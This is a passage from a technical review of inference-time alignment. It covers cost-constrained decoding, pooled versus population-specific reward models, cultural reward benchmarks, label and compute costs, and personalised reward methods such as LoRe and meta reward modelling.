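The second experiment pooled four small language models on the GSM8K mathematics problems. When Gemma-3-1B wrote the candidate solutions, pooling raised accuracy from 43.7% for a single sample to 62.8%, compared with 59.4% for the strongest best-of-K baseline. The pool gave most of its weight to Phi-3.5-mini, which scored 81.5% when it answered the questions itself. The benefit came mainly from using a strong model to evaluate a weaker model's solutions. When Phi-3.5-mini wrote the solutions, the calibrated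 pool scored 84.3% and the best baseline 84.5%.

Adding reward models helps only if their errors differ. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino analyze equally good models with normally distributed scores. If the correlation between any two models' scores is 0.5, then however many are used, they do no better than two independent models. Several reward models trained on the same few labels from a community would probably have highly correlated errors, so training more of them would add little.

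Calibration also needs trusted answers. In mathematics, one reference solution for each problem is enough to grade every candidate automatically. Preferences have no answer key, so members of the population would have to make 4,000 judgements to grade 20 candidates for each of 200 prompts. That may be feasible for a country but is a lot to ask of a single user. Neither experiment used preference data, so it is unknown how well the weights would transfer to opinions or taste.

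### Putting a price on harm

If the developer knows which kind of mistake to guard against, they can train a second model to detect it. Chittepu and colleagues train a reward model $r$ on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model $c$ on judgements of harm. Their method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty while keeping the average cost at or below a budget $\tau$.

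A Lagrange multiplier turns the limit into a price. For a price $\lambda$ per unit of cost, the solution is a tilted distribution again:

$$q_\lambda(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{\,w\,[\,r(y)\, -\, \lambda\, c(y)\,]}$$

The average cost can only fall as $\lambda$ rises, so a binary search can find the smallest $\lambda$ that meets the budget. Any larger value would give up helpfulness for safety that the budget does not require. If a cost model gave C a cost of 1 and the other responses 0, and the budget allowed an average cost of 0.01, the smallest sufficient $\lambda$ at $w = 1$ would be about 5.1. C would then appear 1% of the time, and the true value would be 0.71. This works only because the cost model penalises C as harmful, which the reward model did not.

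Chittepu and colleagues calibrated the price on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. They resampled these data 10,000 times and used a price near the top of the resulting range, as a margin for error. For best-of-20 on Llama-3.2-3B, tighter budgets had the following effects:

| Budget for average cost | Price λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
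| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

The tradeoff becomes much steeper near the end because the decoder can only choose among responses that the base model writes, and few of those are even safer. A cost model's zero point is as arbitrary as a reward model's, so someone has to read actual responses to judge what a given budget permits. The researchers used a budget of −4 for Llama but 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B. A limit on the average cost also allows a few very harmful responses if the rest are mild enough.

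The guarantee applies to sampling whole responses, and Chittepu and colleagues call the calibrated price a heuristic for token-level decoders. When separate reward and cost models scored responses to 1,024 prompts, ARGS, PARGS and controlled decoding were less helpful than the unsteered Llama model, but also less harmful. All three ran at $w = 2$, so the guidance may have been too strong. Among the methods that don't change the model's weights, best-of-20 with the calibrated price best balanced helpfulness and harmlessness, but retraining with the same two kinds of labels did better.

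When GPT-4o-mini served as a second judge, its ratings of best-of-20 barely changed as the weight on safety varied. Its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models, so both scores seem to reflect overall quality. A general-purpose judge may therefore miss the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness that a safety budget controls.

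Calibration needs no new human labels, since the two models score all 40,000 responses. Training those models does require labels, and a population that wants its own idea of harm enforced must supply a second set of judgements in addition to those for the reward (the next section covers how many labels one reward takes).

### Which rewards can anyone learn?

These remedies all start from an existing reward model. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies when a finite amount of preference data is enough to pick good responses. Each response is either good or bad, and the base model writes a good one with probability at least $\gamma$. The learner sees prompts, each with $k$ responses correctly marked as good or bad, and must then choose a good response from $k$ new candidates.

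Hanneke and colleagues prove that the task is learnable exactly when the alignment dimension, a measure of how varied the possible rewards are, is finite. This dimension is the length of the longest list of response pairs for which every way of labeling one response in each pair good and the other bad agrees with some possible reward. If it is infinite, labels on any number of pairs can leave the label of the next pair undetermined.

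Their method learns to compare two responses, then runs a tournament among the candidates. Suppose 3 of 19 candidates are good and every comparison between a good and a bad one is correct. Each good candidate beats all 16 bad ones, while a bad one can beat only the other 15 bad ones, so the candidate with the most wins is good.

They also show that the usual method of learning a reward and then maximising it can fail even when a good response is easy to select. In their example, the possible responses to every prompt have a known order, and all of them up to some cutoff are good. The cutoff varies unpredictably between prompts, so a learned good-or-bad reward cannot reliably predict where it lies for a new one. A selector that compares all the candidates can pick the earliest, which is good if any of them is. A pessimistic reward, the lowest one consistent with the data and with at least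 one candidate being good, also solves this case, but they construct another in which it rejects every candidate. Whether a reward with a continuous scale, like that of most reward models, could avoid these failures is an open question.

The sample-size bound is more directly relevant to small populations. For an error rate $\epsilon$, it is enough to draw $k = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{2}{\epsilon}$ candidates, and the number of labelled prompts grows roughly as

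$$\frac{k^2}{\epsilon}\left(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $d$ is the alignment dimension and $\delta$ the chance that training fails. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, a base model that satisfies the population 20% of the time needs 19 candidates. One that satisfies it 1% of the time needs 369, and the bound on labelled prompts is then nearly 400 times larger.

These are upper bounds with unspecified constants, and nobody has calculated the alignment dimension of a real reward model. The bounds also hold only if the labels are free of errors, and real preference labels are not. Still, the dependence on $\gamma$ suggests that groups whose preferred answers a base model rarely generates could need the most labels, and small communities will often be among them.

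## What does it cost to train a separate reward for each population?

The cheapest option is to collect preferences from everyone without recording who gave them, then train one pooled reward on the whole set. This works if people mostly agree, but if they don't, the pooled reward can misrepresent every group in the data.

### What a pooled reward learns

Suppose 60% of raters belong to a group that chooses response 1 over response 2 nine times in ten, and the other 40% choose response 1 only one time in ten. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between the two responses is log(0.9/0.1), or +2.2, for the larger group and −2.2 for the smaller group. In the pooled data, raters choose response 1 in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of comparisons, so the pooled gap is log(0.58/0.42), about 0.32.

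Both groups have strong preferences here, although a gap that small usually means that people hardly care which response they get. If the base model writes the two responses equally often, the pooled reward at $w = 1$ gives response 1 a 58% probability for everyone. Separate rewards would give it 90% for the larger group and 10% for the smaller one. Stronger guidance helps only the larger group. At $w = 7$, response 1 has a 91% probability, almost the reverse of what the smaller group wants.

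The 58% matches the overall share of choices, which is useful if the aim is distributional alignment with all the raters together. But that share depends on whom the developer recruited. If 70% of raters came from the first group, the pooled gap would double to 0.66, even with every rater's preferences unchanged.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves an impossibility result for this situation: RLHF with a single reward cannot align a model with diverse preferences, and the majority dominates. Its alternative is to learn a reward for each group and train the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. *PAFO* (2026) treats a reward model trained on mixed data as the majority's and continues training it on a minority's preferences to get a second, specialised one. (A single model can also take the population as an input, which the next section covers.)

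### Whose opinions existing reward models match

A developer may not need to train a separate reward if a public reward model already suits the target population. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on OpinionQA, which contains 493 questions from surveys of Americans and the answers of 60 demographic groups. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and the softmax function turned the scores into a distribution of opinions. Elle then measured how close this distribution was to each group's actual answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second test used PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses.

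On PRISM, the models' match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of group. But the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models matched people from the American South with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme political views relatively poorly.

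These scores depend on the scale of the raw rewards used in the softmax, which is arbitrary. A model whose rewards lie close together produces a nearly even spread of answers, which is never very far from anyone's opinions and is closest to those of divided groups. Some of the differences between models, and perhaps some of the ranking of groups, could therefore come from scale. Elle argues that only the order of the rewards affects what a language model learns from them. That is true of best-of-K, but the tilted distribution also depends on the size of the rewards. The tests date from 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

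Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on cultures beyond the United States in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. Their benchmark, CARB, covers ten cultures, each with its own language, and four domains: everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and language. For each of 8,576 prompts, the reward model must pick the one culturally appropriate response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

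The best model on CARB, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%, with 83.4% for German and 69.9% for Arabic. The models did best on safety and worst on values, the domain most relevant to a population-specific reward. A strong language model wrote each correct response using reference material for the right culture, and models given mismatched material wrote the wrong responses. Even on values, a high score therefore shows only that a reward model recognises a culture, and members of that culture might still prefer a different answer.

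Zhang and colleagues also altered responses to find out what the scores depended on. Changing the language, rephrasing the response or removing the culture's name shifted weaker reward models' scores more than changing the cultural fact itself. A decoder guided by such a reward could raise its score by naming the culture and still get the custom wrong.

A reward model's CARB score helps predict how well it works in decoding. When 20 reward models each chose the best of 16 responses, those with higher CARB scores generally produced better results on other cultural tests. Retraining one seven-billion-parameter reward model on data that included cultural preferences raised its score on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB from 54.6% to 75.5%. Some of that data came from the benchmark's own developers, so it may resemble the test.

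### How much a country's own reward helps

Better data for a population should therefore help, but the only direct comparison here is small. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate copy of a general reward model on PRISM data from each of seven countries. They held out 15% of each country's participants and tested how often the models predicted those people's preferences.

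| Country | General reward model | Fine-tuned on the country | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 | +9.3 |
| New Zealand | 56.6 | 62.6 | +6.0 |
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 | +5.5 |
| Canada | 60.4 | 63.6 | +3.2 |
| Israel | 63.0 | 66.0 | +2.9 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 59.9 | +0.3 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 | −2.3 |
| Average | 58.5 | 62.1 | +3.6 |

The average gain is modest, and South Africa would have been better off with the general model. The baselines don't include a model trained on all seven countries' data together. Some of the improvement may come from learning what PRISM conversations are like, which a model could learn from any country's data.

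Oh and colleagues raised the average to 63.4 by dropping the pairs on which the general model agreed with the country and giving less weight to the strongest disagreements. This left only a third to a half of the pairs for training, but people still had to label the full set. The weighting also rests on the assumption that a strong disagreement is more likely to be an error or an outlier than a real cultural difference, so it could suppress the preferences that a country's own reward should capture.

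### Labels

Preference labels are probably the largest cost. ARGS trained its main reward model on the 112,000 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Giving each of 66 countries (about a third of the world's) a dataset of that size would take about 7.4 million pairs. If each pair took one minute to label and labellers earned $8 an hour, wages would come to about $15,000 per country and $1 million in total. A large AI company could easily afford that, but finding the labellers would be harder.

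PRISM is one of the broadest datasets available. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) linked the ratings of 1,500 English-speaking participants to individual profiles. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the participants came from 75 countries, with census-matched samples of 300 each in the United Kingdom and the United States. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) notes that those two countries supplied over 40% of the participants. That leaves fewer than 900 people for the other 73 countries, an average of about 12 per country.

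The median PRISM participant had six conversations, and conversations averaged 3.4 turns. Elle counts 27,172 conversations in the whole dataset, but given those numbers, they must be turns. That is about 18 turns per person and 220 for an average country outside the two big samples. A turn can give more than one pair if the participant rated several responses, but the average country's total would still be hundreds of times smaller than HH-RLHF. At 18 pairs per person, matching HH-RLHF would take more than 6,000 people in each country, four times as many as took part in all of PRISM.

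The other large datasets go deeper without covering many more populations:

| Dataset | People and places | Labels per person or group |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people, 75 countries | Median of 6 conversations per person |
| Community Alignment | About 3,500 people, 5 countries | Median of 26 conversations per person |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Many countries, very uneven | For general tasks, 10.8% of annotators in Canada, 0.4% in Brazil |

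*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, reports that at least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts. This overlap helps show whether groups disagree about the same responses or merely discussed different subjects. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had no annotators from Japan, Kenya or Nigeria for general tasks, though some of its multilingual annotators came from each of these countries.

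A population needs fewer than 112,000 pairs if it can fine-tune a general reward model, as Oh and colleagues did, but they still had to leave out several countries because too few people had taken part. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) warns that a separate reward estimated from a minority's limited data can be extremely inaccurate. The problem is worst for individual users, who each provide few examples and have none when they start. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a separate reward model for each user will overfit, meaning that it memorises the few examples it has and predicts new choices badly.

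Language models can also write the pairs. Agarwal and colleagues used survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries to generate roughly 500,000 synthetic preference pairs, about 25,000 per country. This method is far cheaper than asking people to compare responses, but each preference is a language model's guess, based on a person's survey answers, about which of two pieces of advice that person would choose.

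### Training, storage and serving

Measured training costs are hard to find. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that many papers give only the amount of data, the hardware or the cost of the whole project. It finds that GPU-hours tend to rise with model and dataset size, but also depend on factors such as text length and the share of parameters that training updates.

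Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Khanov and colleagues trained their reward model for one pass over the data, with texts of up to 512 tokens. For seven billion parameters and 112,000 pairs of texts, that is at most $4.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or about 11 hours on one A100 GPU running at 40% of its peak speed. Sixty-six such models would take about 710 GPU-hours. Trying several training settings would multiply this, but training would probably still cost much less than the labels.

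Storage is also manageable. At two bytes per parameter, a seven-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB, and 66 of them take 924 GB. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce this a great deal by leaving the original weights unchanged and adding the product of two narrow matrices to some of them. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it has only 65,536. Adapting two such matrices in each of a model's 32 layers takes about 8 MB per population. All 66 adapters and the one model they share would fit in 14.6 GB.

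Adapters don't reduce the number of people who have to compare responses, however. Cai and colleagues include them in their warning about overfitting.

The number of GPUs needed for serving depends on how many rewards must be ready at once. Each response uses only its own population's reward, so the computation per response doesn't grow with the number of populations. But an 80 GB GPU holds only five full reward models of this size, so keeping all 66 loaded would take 14 GPUs, and those assigned to small populations would often sit idle. Loading models on demand takes fewer GPUs but makes users wait. With adapters, one GPU can hold the shared model and every population's adapter.

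The survey also notes that even a reward call that needs a moderate amount of compute becomes a bottleneck when a search makes many of them, as ARGS does. This rules out many of the best models on CARB, where seven of the top ten were generative reward models, which write out a judgement instead of returning a score directly and usually need much more compute per call. The best conventional reward model on CARB averaged 73.0% and has 27 billion parameters, so it would also need a lot of compute for token-level guidance.

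### Smaller groups multiply the count

Countries are broad groups, and splitting each of the 66 by sex and four age bands gives 528 narrower ones. The figures below are calculated from the assumptions above, not measured. The test pairs are enough to measure a reward model's accuracy to within about three percentage points.

| Cost | One population | 66 countries | 528 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 112,000 | 7.4 million | 59 million |
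| Test pairs | 1,000 | 66,000 | 528,000 |
| GPU-hours for training | 11 | 710 | 5,650 |
| Storage, full models | 14 GB | 924 GB | 7.4 TB |
| Storage, adapters and shared model | 14 GB | 14.6 GB | 18.4 GB |

If we add three levels of education, as Agarwal and colleagues did when they chose a representative sample, there are 24 groups per country and 1,584 in total. Their 100 respondents per country would average about four per group, which is enough to keep the sample balanced but not to learn what each group prefers.

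The number of groups grows quickly as more traits are used to define them. Elle used 12 traits to describe Americans, including income, religion and marital status. Combining every option gives nearly 97 million possible groups in one country, many of them empty. Nobody can train a separate reward for each group, so any system that serves groups this specific has to share what it learns between them.

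### Checking and replacing the rewards

Each reward also needs testing on people whose labels weren't used to train it. The average gain of 3.6 points in the seven-country experiment is close to the margin of error with 1,000 test pairs, and with 300 pairs the margin is more than five points. A small population may therefore provide too few test pairs to show whether its own reward is better than the general one. Several pairs from the same person also provide less information than the same number from different people.

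Accuracy on preference pairs is only an indirect check, so people also need to judge what the decoder writes. Agarwal and colleagues tuned language models for five countries but recruited evaluators for only three, because the recruitment platform, Prolific, didn't have enough participants in Malaysia or Zimbabwe. Validation may well be hardest for populations that also have little preference data.

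These costs recur. A new family of base models may need new reward models or prefix scorers. The preference pairs can be reused, but they become less relevant as models and people's views change. PRISM's participants compared responses of under 50 words from the chatbots of the time, and a newer model may write longer answers with different faults. The survey round behind PLURAL ran from 2017 to 2022.

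### The same guidance weight can steer populations unequally

Even good separate rewards may not be comparable. Suppose two populations both tend to prefer response 1, but the first chooses it 90% of the time and the second 65%. The Bradley-Terry reward gaps between the two responses are then 2.2 and 0.62. If the base model writes both responses equally often, then at $w = 1.5$ decoding produces response 1 for the first population 96% of the time and for the second 72%.

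That would be reasonable if the second population really cared less. But a 65% rate can also come from careless labelling, confusing instructions or a population that combines two opposed groups, as in the pooled example. In those cases, the second population gets weaker steering because its data are worse.

Small datasets can also inflate the reward's scale. If one response wins all three of its comparisons, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between its reward and the others' grows, so no finite gap minimizes the loss. The size of the reward then depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large values. Two populations with identical preferences could end up with very different scales because one had fewer labels.

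Khanov and colleagues used a different weight for each family of models, so even a single reward needs its weight set separately for each family. A developer could instead divide each reward by its standard deviation over the base model's responses to a shared set of prompts. This makes the scales equal, but it removes real differences in how much people care. Choosing each $w$ to give the same KL divergence from the base model has a similar drawback. Best-of-K doesn't depend on the reward's scale, so it selects as strongly for a population that is almost indifferent as for one that cares a lot.

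The most direct solution is to let members of each population compare outputs at several guidance weights and choose the one they like best. With four weights and 300 comparisons at each, this takes another 1,200 judgements per population, or about 79,000 for 66 countries.

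## Can one learned reward serve many populations?

Much of what makes a response good does not depend on the reader. Nearly everyone wants answers that are correct, clear and on topic. Training a separate reward for each population means relearning these shared preferences every time. A developer can avoid most of this repetition by training the common part once and adding a small part for each population. That small part can be weights on a few existing rewards, a written description, or a short list of numbers fitted to some preference comparisons.

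### Mixing a few rewards while decoding

The developer trains several rewards once and gives each population its own weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$:

$$r(x,y) = a_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + a_n r_n(x,y)$$

Mudgal and colleagues combined two prefix scorers, one for helpfulness and harmlessness and one for length. Using the first scorer alone made responses longer. Adding the length scorer with a negative weight held the length down, but the responses then won fewer comparisons.

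GenARM can do the same. Its rewards are log-probabilities from small language models, so a weighted sum of rewards becomes a product of token probabilities:

$$\pi(z) \propto p(z \mid x, y^{t-1}) \prod_i \pi_i(z \mid x, y^{t-1})^{\,w a_i}$$

Xu and colleagues used this to trade helpfulness against harmlessness without retraining. Each reward adds one call per token, so five rewards take 640 calls for a 128-token response, no matter how many populations share them.

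*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) mixes models instead of rewards. Its method, MOD, starts with several copies of a language model, each tuned for one objective, and combines their predictions for every token. Suppose tuning has turned each copy into the tilted distribution for its own reward, and the weights sum to one. Then

$$\prod_i \left(\frac{p\,e^{w r_i}}{Z_i}\right)^{a_i} \propto\; p\; e^{\,w(a_1 r_1 + \dots + a_n r_n)}$$

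so the combined model is the tilted distribution for the mixed reward.

The introduction's responses A, B and C have base probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. One group's reward gives them 0, 1 and 2, and another group's gives them 2, 1 and 0. At $w = 1$, the model tuned for the first group produces A, B and C 28%, 38% and 34% of the time, and the model tuned for the second produces them 83%, 15% and 2% of the time. Mixing the two rewards with equal weights gives every response a reward of 1, so the combined model is the same as the base model. If the decoder picked one of the two tuned models at random for each response, the shares would be 55%, 27% and 18%. Mixing rewards is meant to find a compromise between the groups, not to reproduce the spread of their views.

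The formula holds for whole responses, but MOD works token by token, so in the example it opens with "Perhaps" 42% of the time instead of 40%. The MOD paper acknowledges that this can degrade performance. A bigger drawback for populations is that MOD needs a tuned copy of the language model for every objective. *PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the obstacle to using MOD with many preferences.

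Someone also has to choose the weights. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) recomputes them for each block of text, using the worst case across the objectives, so the guidance favours whichever objective is doing badly. This takes less than 4.5% more time per token than other controlled decoding methods. In tests on up to ten values, rights and duties from the ValuePrism dataset, the worst-off objective always did better with these weights than with equal weights, but both methods did worse as the number of objectives grew.

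A worst-case rule needs comparable rewards. In this test, a single model scored every objective, so the scores shared a scale. With separately trained rewards, the "worst-off" objective could just be the one with the lowest arbitrary zero point.

A new population only has to supply its weights, one for each reward, to join such a system. Five rewards and 66 countries would need 330 weights. But the existing rewards must already measure what the population cares about. People may also find it hard to say how much helpfulness they would give up for brevity.

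### One reward that reads a description

PAD lets people state a preference in words. Its reward model reads the description $p$, turns it into a list of weights, and multiplies these by features of the text:

$$r(p, x, y) = w_p \cdot \phi(x, y)$$

The features $\phi$ are the same for everyone, and only $w_p$ changes. $w_p$ is a list of numbers, one per feature, whereas the guidance weight $w$ is a single number. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results.

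With this form, scoring unfinished text also takes little computation. A value function averages the reward over possible endings, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. So one network can predict the average features $\psi$ of the finished response, and the value for any user is $w_p \cdot \psi$. In the introduction's example, the base model follows "Perhaps" with B 75% of the time and with C 25%. If B has features (1, 2) and C has (2, 0), the averages are (1.25, 1.5). The value is 1.25 for a user who cares only about the first feature and 1.5 for one who cares only about the second. The exact token rule averages exponentials of the reward, so it can't be separated into user weights and average features in this way.

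In practice, PAD's features are token log-probabilities from a language model, compared with those of a reference model. Chen and colleagues first fix the weights and train the network on preference pairs to learn general features. They then freeze those features and train only the part that turns a description into weights. Like ARGS, PAD uses the reward to score the base model's most likely next tokens, but it needs only one reward model for all preferences.

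Chen and colleagues also bound the loss on a preference that was absent from training. It is at most

$$|H| \; \phi_{\max} \; \min_j \lVert w_{\text{new}} - w_j \rVert$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of one token's features, and the last factor is the distance to the nearest preference already solved. If $|H|$ is the number of tokens, a 128-token response with $\phi_{\max} = 1$ and a distance of 0.1 could lose up to 12.8 points. A weight list of length 1 could earn at most 128, so the guarantee is useful only when a similar preference was in the training set. The bound also assumes that the features can express the new preference at all.

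According to Chen and colleagues, PAD outperforms methods that retrain the model and generalises to unseen preferences. A new population only has to supply a description. That works well for preferences such as "concise" or "written for experts", both among their examples. The differences between Chileans' and Mexicans' preferences are much harder to describe, and if the description is wrong, the reward will be too.

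### Shared features and a short list of weights

The weights can also come from people's choices. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, borrow an idea from recommendation systems, which predict a person's taste in films from a few ratings because many people's tastes overlap. Each user or group $u$ gets its own list of weights:

$$r_u(x, y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x, y)$$

Suppose someone asks how to tell their parents about a career change. One response is direct and the other shows more regard for the family. The first group gives directness a weight of 0.8 and regard for the family 0.2, while the second group gives them 0.3 and 0.7.

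| | Directness | Regard for family | Reward, first group | Reward, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The groups rank the responses in opposite orders. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group chooses response 1 77% of the time and the second 31%. A pooled reward trained on equal numbers from each group would see 54%. (Real learned features rarely have such clear names.)

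If a third group chooses response 1 in 62% of similar comparisons, the implied reward gap is 0.49, so the group's weights must be about 0.62 and 0.38. With 20 comparisons, the margin of error on the first weight is about 0.23, which is small enough to rule out the second group's weights but not the first group's. With 220, the number of PRISM turns from an average country outside the two big samples, the margin shrinks to about 0.07. Either number is far too few to train an entire reward model. These margins assume that the comparisons are independent, but several comparisons from one person are not.

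LoRe learns the features and the weights together. It minimises the Bradley-Terry loss over all users, averaging each user's loss over that user's comparisons so that users who gave many labels don't dominate the fit. For a new user, it freezes the features and fits only the weights. The features can be as simple as one extra layer on an existing reward model. If that model represents each response by 4,096 numbers, two features take 8,192 trainable parameters.

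Bose and colleagues require the weights to be positive or zero and to add up to one. This keeps the rewards on a similar scale, but it also means that if every feature favours response 1, the model predicts that every user prefers response 1. Someone who dislikes detail can be represented only if one of the features rewards brevity. If two responses differ only in something that no feature measures, such as their use of religious language, they get the same reward for every group, whatever its weights.

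Two earlier methods adapt a shared reward to each user differently. PAL places each user at a point in the space of responses and scores a response by its distance from that point. The point is a weighted combination of a few prototypes, so a new user again needs only a short list of weights. VPL (variational preference learning) uses a network to convert a user's past comparisons into a list of numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input. It needs comparisons from a new user but does not fit any weights for that user.

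Cai and colleagues' meta reward modelling, from January 2026, keeps LoRe's formula but changes the training. They argue that a few comparisons are not enough to fit weights from scratch, so the system should learn a good starting point. In each round, the system uses 10% of a user's comparisons to move the shared starting weights one step towards that user. It then tests the adapted weights on the other 90% and adjusts both the starting weights and the features to improve the result. After training on many users, a single step from the starting weights brings them much closer to a user's preferences.

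The method also gives more weight to users it predicts badly. It multiplies each user's loss $L$ by $\sigma((L - \tau)/0.5)$, where $\tau$ is the median loss in the batch. The factor is 0.73 for a user whose loss is 0.5 above the median and 0.27 for one whose loss is 0.5 below it.

### Accuracy on seen and unseen users

Cai and colleagues compared these methods on data from 1,287 people in PRISM, with about six conversations each, and 40 people in a set of Reddit summaries, with thousands of comparisons each. Data from half of the people, the "seen" users, helped train the features. The other half, the "unseen" users, only supplied comparisons for adapting the reward to them, with a limit of 50 per person on Reddit. The figures below are the percentages of held-out comparisons that each method predicted correctly, with 100 training comparisons per seen user on Reddit.

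| Method | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | Reddit, seen | Reddit, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model, no training | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Pooled reward | 64.3 | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| VPL | 64.6 | 64.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| PAL | 61.7 | 61.4 | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| LoRe | 63.0 | 63.1 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| Meta reward modelling | 64.8 | 64.9 | 68.7 | 69.0 |
| The same, on a newer reward model | 65.3 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.6 |

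The pooled reward, which uses no information about individual users, does as well as or better than VPL, PAL and LoRe on PRISM. Cai and colleagues present the last row as their main result, but most of the other methods use the older reward model. When both use the same reward model, meta reward modelling beats the pooled reward by 0.7 points for unseen PRISM users and by 1.2 points on Reddit. These are averages over 20 random splits, so the improvement is probably real, but it is small.

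Training on the pooled data raised accuracy on PRISM by almost five points over the general reward model. A similar pooled reward might have matched the average gain that Oh and colleagues got from separate rewards for seven countries, though the experiments differ in their users and models.

The lack of a gap between seen and unseen users may mean that the methods learn mostly what users have in common, rather than that they adapt well to new populations. On Reddit, seen users supplied twice as many comparisons as unseen ones, which should have helped them if the individual weights mattered much. Cai and colleagues also found that a second base reward function improved results only slightly, and that adding more made no noticeable difference. With one function, a user's weight can only scale the reward (or flip it, if negative), so nearly everyone ranks responses the same way. The gain from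 the second function is therefore a rough measure of what personal weights add.

They also looked at the tenth of users whom each method predicted worst. On PRISM, meta reward modelling was right only 38% of the time for this group, which is worse than random guessing, and other methods did worse still. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign of atypical preferences, but each user had few held-out comparisons. If every user had ten and the method were 65% accurate for everyone, the lowest tenth would still have an accuracy of about 37% by chance. The figure is therefore not evidence that the method fails a particular kind of person.

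These users are all individuals. A country or community could fit one list of weights to many people's comparisons. Pooling the comparisons would reduce the noise but also average over disagreements within the group.

### Personalized RewardBench

If people in PRISM mostly agree about which response is better, a personalised reward has little to add. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pairs in which only the user's own interests should decide which response is better. It has 2,830 questions from different users, each with a rubric listing what the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that followed the rubric and one that avoided it.

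The results below are averages over all the pairs, calculated from the published figures for three subject areas.

| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74.8 |
| InternLM2-7B | 71.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 68.8 |
| GPO, personalised | 64.8 |
| VPL, personalised | 64.7 |
| SynthesizeMe, personalised | 60.3 |
| Pooled reward | 59.3 |
| PAL, personalised | 50.0 |

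GPO predicts a preference from examples of earlier ones, and SynthesizeMe writes a description of the user from their past choices. VPL and GPO beat the pooled reward on this benchmark by more than five points, but general reward models with no information about the user outperformed all the personalised ones. The personalised models were trained on a different dataset, and Ma and colleagues had to adapt them because the benchmark has only one question per user. The comparison therefore puts methods that rely on a user's history at a disadvantage.

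Surprisingly, a model can score 70% without knowing whom it is judging for. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal rubrics and what people generally want. Their human ratings suggest another reason. Annotators rated the rubric-following responses 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.3 to 4.6. Both are good, but the rubric-following responses are consistently rated higher, and a general reward model can use that difference. The top score may be less reliable because Gemini-3-Flash was judging its own writing.

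Adding the user's history to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to turn the history into a rubric. Giving the reward models this rubric restored the lost accuracy and often improved on it. With the true rubric, they were nearly perfect. So the reward models can apply a stated preference, and the difficult part is inferring it from a user's past requests.

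Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) address the same difficulty in *P-GenRM* with a generative reward model that writes a structured evaluation for each user. They argue that earlier personalised rewards reduce varied preferences to a small, fixed set of principles and generalise poorly to new users who have given little feedback. Their eight-billion-parameter model outperformed 70-billion-parameter baselines, and extra computation for each judgement added about three points. Like other generative reward models, it would be too slow to guide every token, but a best-of-K decoder could use it.

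### Does personalisation help?

Published results conflict. Bose and colleagues report that LoRe predicts preferences more accurately than earlier methods and generalises better to unseen users. But according to Kang's summary in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) found that rewards without personalisation often match or exceed personalised ones, both in predicting choices and in the quality of text generated with them.

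The amount of data per person explains part of the conflict. In Cai and colleagues' tests, LoRe did worse than the pooled reward on PRISM, where each person supplied about three conversations for training, and better on Reddit, where each user seen in training supplied 100 comparisons.

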